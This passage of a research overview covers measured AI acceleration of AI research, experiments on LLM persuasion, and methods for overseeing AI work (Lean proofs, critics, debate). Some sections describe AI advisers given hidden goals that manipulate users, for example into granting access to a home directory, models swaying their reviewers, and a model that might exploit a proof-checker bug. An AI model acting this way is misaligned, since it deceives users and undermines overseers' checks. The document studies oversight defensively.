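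METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 could still be right. All these figures apply to well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

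METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

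Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how to speed up their research. But the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

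Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Progress in effective compute comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods normally supply between half and two thirds of that progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

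Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the rate of discovery is then proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed to sustain the faster pace grows over time. Cotra roughly estimates that it is tenfold today, as if each researcher had ten days to work in each calendar day.

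Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure of ten. The match is not strong evidence, because staff estimates are unreliable and, as she acknowledges, the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten. Conversely, anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible has a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

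### When did Anthropic meet its threshold?

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

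In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because the condition covers progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. Acting on expectations is sensible when safeguards take time to build. But an announcement based on expectations does not independently confirm METR's finding that progress has already doubled.

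The difference between 1.97 and 2 does not matter for safety, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of 2. A numerical threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertainty. If the rule required action once a company could no longer rule out a doubling, Anthropic would have had to act, because the interval includes 2.

### Why code counts and staff estimates mislead

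Companies can measure code output far more easily than research progress. Anthropic reported that its code output had grown about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much this might speed up researchers. If they used to spend a share β of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor of M, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speed-up of M^β. For researchers who spent half their time coding, an eightfold rise gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. Related formulas gave between 2.3 and 2.9. An eightfold rise in code output is therefore compatible with a much smaller rise in research progress.

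Even these lower figures assume that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the speed-up is 2. If it writes four times as many, the speed-up is 1.4. Kwa presents the calculation as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. One reader replied to Kwa that they use faster coding to test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

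Asking staff how much faster they work has different problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their own productivity.

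In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI made open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that benefited most. The true effect could therefore be much larger than either figure.

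People also take on different work once they have AI. METR separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work. Suppose a researcher has AI make an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken eight hours by hand. That is a 48-fold speed-up, but if the chart was worth less than an hour of work, the research has hardly advanced. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* likewise recommends that estimates of acceleration account for low-value tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

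### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published measurements of the work its agents do inside the company. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

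In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

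The doubling since March is good evidence that the agents have improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because researchers choose what to delegate. The figures understate the gain if researchers have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI's agents also succeed about half the time (46%) on real research work that takes half a day, which is far shorter than the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured on tasks with checkable answers.

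Google DeepMind looked for a change of pace in its own progress and, in an October report, described no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

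In an interview published on November 29 and reported on by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The effect of that help may have grown since October. But AI can be a major factor without speeding up progress if human researchers are finding fewer improvements and AI only makes up the difference.

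AI may have accelerated research at Anthropic and not at Google DeepMind, since the companies have different models and use them differently. But each company used its own index, and only Anthropic's figures come with a long outside investigation, so the contrast could also come from differences in measurement.

### Work that no program can check

Agents do best at research work when a program can confirm the result. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. Researchers also have to judge which questions are worth asking and whether an argument is good. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require such judgments.

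In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is weak evidence about AI research in particular, but researchers in any field need to tell good arguments from bad ones.

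The models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and recent ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful to the staff, so a design can evidently pass this bar without being good enough to adopt. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade each answer, and they may reasonably disagree.

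These results are consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic. Research can go much faster when people choose the questions and AI does most of the coding and testing, even if the models' own judgement remains poor. The results are evidence against a different claim, that AI can already replace researchers.

A more direct test of replacement is to give agents a whole research project. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents could not have seen in training. The agents had six days, a virtual machine and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the original researchers then judged whether the work was good enough to publish. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges may have favoured approaches like their own. But the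 method tests whether an agent can choose its own experiments and recognise a result worth reporting, which OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks do not measure.

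## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

AI systems are easier to compare with people on persuasion than on most abilities, because researchers can randomly assign participants to talk with one or the other in the same experiment and measure how much their answers change. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes early studies in which models matched or outperformed human writers and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. In larger trials since then, models have been more persuasive than people, but the size of their lead depends on who the human persuaders are and the conditions under which they compete.

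### From debates to paid persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received personal information about the participant. With this information, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

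*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the version published in 2025 had 900 participants and an almost identical result, 81.2%. This is an increase in odds, not in the number of people GPT-4 persuaded. If two debaters are equally good, each has even odds of doing better than the other. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.81 to 1, or a 64.4% chance.

The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard, a weakness that *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) aimed to fix. Its first experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned more for correct answers. Others earned a bonus for persuading quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried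 to persuade a separate group of quiz takers in the same way.

| Answer the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers. These rates include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders remained about as effective as at the start.

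### Why models persuade, and what happens to accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some models more persuasive than others. They had 76,977 people in the UK each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, but included no human persuaders for comparison. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

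Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on storytelling or moral values were less effective. Personal information added only about 0.4 points on average, much less than the debate experiment had suggested. The later result is better evidence about personalisation, because the debate experiment was far smaller and had a wide 95% interval, from 26% to 161%.

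The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

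The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, training a model to be truthful would not necessarily make it less persuasive.

### Against debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with a person or an AI model, without being told which. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed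 for prizes of up to £1,000.

The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
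| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap, but the improvement in the debaters' own results could have been due to chance. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans.

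Most of the AI's lead came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to about human length and speed, the models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The number of checkable claims the models made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The models are therefore superhuman persuaders under these conditions, but not because they choose better arguments than a champion debater. The conditions also held the humans back, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. The models' lead might be smaller in speech, because listeners can take in only so many words a minute. People may also give more weight to a friend or doctor than to the strangers in these experiments.

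### Changing opinions, actions and later views

A change in someone's survey answers right after a conversation may not last or affect what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The sums were small, but this was a fair test of the canvassers' professional skill because their firm had previously raised money for the same charity.

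The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

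Even when measured immediately, a change in opinion may also not be matched by a change in action. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They compared it with information cards, not with human persuaders. On public policy, the model changed opinions and got more people to sign a petition, but did not significantly increase donations. On investments, it got more people to stake part of a bonus on their chosen strategy. On health supplements, it changed some opinions but had no significant effect on action. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from one country may not apply elsewhere.

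### From experiments to real campaigns

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Experimenters pay people to have these conversations, but a real campaign has to find people who are willing to talk, so the most effective method is also one of the hardest to use on a large number of people.

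Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, and 1% of them have a full conversation with an AI model. If the model moves those 10,000 people by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million changes by 0.13 points. If the effect on them is 1.9 points months later, the average change is about 0.02 points. An advertisement that moved everyone by 0.2 points would change average opinion more. But a human canvasser would need more than 2,300 hours to hold the 10,000 conversations at 14 minutes each, while a model can hold thousands at once.

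Evidence from identified influence campaigns also suggests that the main obstacle is reaching people. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert campaigns it had recently disrupted did not appear to have gained meaningfully larger audiences by using its models. The campaigns mostly used the models for tasks such as writing and translating posts, so this is weak evidence about the effects of long conversations with current models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with the public.

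AI could also replace less effective kinds of campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Here too, the people had already agreed to take part.

Companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble reaching people, because hundreds of millions already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics. A small slant in a chatbot's answers, repeated over many conversations, could matter more than a covert campaign that few people notice. Researchers do not yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people become resistant.

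### Why companies disagree about a threshold

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

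Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of dangers for further research. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators, or as a matter for its usage rules.

Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it distinguishes from persuasion by facts and evidence. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls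 the threshold exploratory and does not recommend very costly security for such models, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

The companies therefore agree on more than their policies suggest. If manipulation causes harm slowly and society can respond, it may not meet OpenAI's requirement that a danger be instantaneous or irremediable. Google also accepts the point about speed, but uses it to decide how strong safeguards should be rather than whether to set a threshold.

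European rules have since narrowed the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but sets no capability levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand.

This is a reasonable argument about reach, which pre-release tests can't measure. But a developer can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. In the 2025 experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies.

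The trials also weaken the claim that persuasion is too hard to measure. They provide less evidence that its effects are severe, because most of the change in opinion disappears within months. AI systems would already have crossed a threshold based only on outperforming human persuaders, but that would not show that severe harm was likely. Google avoids this problem by requiring severe harm in its wording, but it does not specify how large or lasting a "substantial" change must be.

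### Persuading the reviewer

A persuasive system could also influence the person who is supposed to judge its work. In the quiz experiment, the quiz takers, like reviewers, had a reason to get the answer right, and they knew their partner's advice might be unhelpful. Claude still led them to the wrong answer more often than a paid person did. In the 2026 trials, people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

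Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested decisions more directly by asking 120 people to hire a candidate, choose an investment, pick a business strategy, and decide which files a coding agent could access. In two of each person's four tasks, the AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as promoting the weaker candidate or getting access to the user's whole home directory. People made the decision that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some might have made the same decision anyway, and the experiment did not compare the AI with a human adviser.

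Half of the experiment tested a defence in which a second, weaker model, the "warden", read the conversation and privately warned the user about possible manipulation. The warnings cut the hidden adviser's success rate to 30.4%, but they also made people less likely to accept good advice, lowering the success rate of honest advisers by 8.6 percentage points. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where it often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

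These participants were online workers making low-stakes decisions, and the researchers had told the models to mislead them. Professional reviewers with more time and access to records might be harder to sway. The experiments show that a conversation with a capable model can impair someone's judgement, but they did not measure how often a model would try to mislead its own reviewers.

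## How can people check work they could not do themselves?

A capable system can persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong answer, so the safest checks do not depend on how convincing the work sounds. Such checks are possible because an answer can be much easier to confirm than to find. For example, few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Some kinds of work are easier to check this way than others.

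| Kind of work | Examples | What people check | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | Formal proofs, code with complete tests | What the proof or tests are meant to establish | The program confirms the wrong thing |
| Checkable in steps | Long written proofs, calculations | One alleged error at a time | An error that nobody points out |
| Open to judgement only, or to later outcomes | Research plans, policy advice | The whole argument, often with AI help | A convincing wrong answer |

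Different parts of one project can need different kinds of checking. In a plan for a bridge, a program can check the arithmetic and an engineer can check a disputed load calculation, but whether the town needs a bridge is a matter of judgement.

### Trusting a proof without following it

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. In the Lean language, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a program called the kernel checks them. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). The kernel checks that the result fits the definition of "even" and that a rule permits each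 rewriting. It rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

In October 2026, one of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and completed a Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two other central problems in the field.

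A person who can't follow this proof can still rely on it if the kernel is sound, the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and the theorem means what they think it means. They don't need to trust the model, because its motives and persuasive skill don't affect whether each step is valid.

For very long proofs, formal checking is more reliable than human review. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. After repairs, the proof ran to more than 500 pages, and it passed a formal check only in November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. The company Axiom Math formalised an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. That proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it. While formalising it, the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published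 papers.

Formal checking used to be too slow for routine use. Seewoo Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) describes a project to check a single proof, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 and a large team finished in July 2022. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, the company could formalise the same proof in 30 hours.

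### Why people still have to read the statement

A proof assistant's kernel confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is the theorem people had in mind. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the proof assistant Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equality with a subtraction of this kind, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but in a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total only for 6. Anyone who tried the statement on 20 would have seen the problem, because 3 and 3 satisfy it even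 though they add up to 6.

For the local smoothing conjecture, a reader has to confirm that the formal definitions of the wave and its concentration match Sogge's and that the theorem covers every dimension. A version limited to two dimensions would only repeat what three mathematicians proved in 2019. Checking the statement takes some knowledge of the field, but much less than following the proof. Statements are easiest to check when they are short and use definitions that many people have already examined. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the example of another OpenAI result, on the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for tricks.

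A formal theorem can also be correct but prove less than the papers published with it claim. In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and that Lean checked one. Six accompanying papers argue, among other things, that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Mathematicians still have to check those arguments themselves.

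A formal proof also does not show that the version written in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may replace the flawed step with a different one that works. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn from the written argument, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, but this does not prevent a specialist from confirming that a particular nine-line statement is right.

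Checking statements takes time, and AI systems now produce proofs faster than people read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that in many cases nobody had yet done them systematically. Lean has had at least one bug that affected its kernel's soundness, and a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might exploit another. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces this risk. The certificates are still valuable. The three papers that OpenAI had withdrawn by then, because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

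Some mathematicians object to the whole approach. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up the attention this requires. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results checked in Lean but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself.

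These are good objections if the aim is to understand mathematics, and OpenAI partly accepts them. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For oversight, though, it is often enough to know that a result is correct. An engineer, for example, can use a proven algorithm without knowing why it works.

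The bigger limitation is that most work cannot be fully stated in formal terms. A developer can prove that a payment program never crashes, but not that it treats customers fairly. In OpenAI's October 26 announcement, the results in mathematics and computer science came with Lean proofs, but a group of physicists had to examine the physics result.

### Checking one alleged error at a time

A person who cannot judge a 50-page argument may still be able to judge a specific objection to it. Suppose a long proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for small numbers, but a critic points out that n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The reviewer can confirm this with simple arithmetic, without understanding the rest of the proof.

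*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI models that counts an answer as correct if no critic can establish an error in it within a fixed limit on time and effort. By design, the test can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, because the critics may miss an error.

The models also write the questions, because people may no longer be able to write hard enough ones. One model proposes a question and its own answer, and all the other models try to find fault with both. If any objection holds up, the question is dropped. This stops a model from winning by asking something impossible or ambiguous. Another model then answers the question, and the model that wrote the question can accept the answer or criticise it. A valid criticism identifies a specific error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.

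When the two models disagree about a criticism, they debate it for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes, and a person decides only if the vote is not unanimous. Marro and colleagues convert the outcomes into ratings with a formula much like the one Ho and colleagues used for benchmarks:

probability that the answer survives = σ(answerer's strength − question's difficulty).

A question's difficulty has two parts, one for the model that wrote it and one for the question itself. Nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard in advance.

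The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions, and there were 2,464 attempted answers. The human judges had a master's degree or a PhD in mathematics or computer science and spent about 90 hours on the cases that reached them.

The resulting ratings agreed well with results from three mathematics competitions that have known answers, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). They also predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the fitting, compared with 65% for a simple guess based on the average. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models differed so much in ability that almost any sensible mathematics test would put GPT-3.5 last.

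Weak judges did well, which is the more important result for oversight. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with a single model, even GPT-3.5, the ranking hardly changed. In a separate analysis that used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, the models' critiques agreed with it 88–96% of the time, while the models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly. In this setting, judging a specific objection was much easier than solving the problem.

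Marro and colleagues also looked for errors that the critics had missed. In 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The share was 14–18% when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% when both came from leading models. The critics may miss few errors by leading models, or those models may make the same errors as each other, which this comparison would not detect.

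The method works only where wrong answers contain errors that someone can point to and check, and the experiment covered only mathematics. Marro and colleagues warn that the method could give false assurance if models learned to make errors that their judges could not recognise. The human judges could use AI models for help, so their verdicts were not fully independent of the kind of system they were judging. Results may also change when better critics appear, which is partly an advantage because researchers can rerun the same questions with stronger critics instead of writing a new test.

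### When only judgement or time can assess the work

Many important outputs cannot be judged good or bad by checking any single step. A ten-year plan for a school system may contain no false statements and still be a bad plan. METR's staff faced this problem when they graded the AI-written evaluation designs described earlier. Waiting for results gives better evidence, but the results may take years and depend on luck, and a serious mistake may be impossible to undo.

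"Scalable oversight" is research on how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems on work the judges could not do themselves. Researchers can tell whether the supervision worked only if they know the right answers, so most experiments use questions with known answers, which they hide from the judge.

**Experts can score work that non-experts supervised.** In 2021, Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model knows more than the people supervising it but less than available experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then score the result, which shows how much the supervision missed. In 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, reported an early version of this test. Participants answered exam questions, and questions about long texts they had little time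 to read, while chatting with a model they knew to be unreliable. The researchers scored the answers against known answers instead of using experts. With the model's help, participants did better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

This design tests a supervision method before anyone has to rely on it, but it needs experts who are better than the model. As models surpass the experts in a domain, researchers can limit the supervisor's time or information instead. Those results are less certain to apply to a supervisor who has all the time and information needed and still does not understand the work.

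An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work and describes them to a human judge. In 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, another OpenAI team reported that its critic caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critic also flagged bugs that did not exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs.

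False alarms were still a problem in 2026, when the "warden" model described earlier also made people less willing to accept good advice. A critic works best when the judge can verify each objection, as in Marro and colleagues' mathematical questions. It helps less with the plan for the school system, because a reviewer may be unable to tell a valid objection from one that only sounds plausible.

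*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Suppose an argument has ten main claims, each resting on ten smaller ones, and so on for six levels. The judge could not check all million basic claims at the bottom. But an opponent who knows where the error is can choose one claim to challenge at each level, and after six choices the judge has to check only one basic claim. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to problems far too hard to solve alone.

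A real debater may be fairly sure that a conclusion is wrong but unable to find the faulty step, especially if the other side has hidden it in a complicated argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues identified conditions in 2025 under which debate can remain reliable despite such arguments. In their version, one model breaks a problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it does not have to find the exact error. Real problems may not meet the conditions required for this guarantee.

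The first experiments with modern language models were encouraging. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. But the judges mostly lacked information rather than the ability to understand it, and the debates gave them some of that information in quotations that a program had confirmed as genuine.

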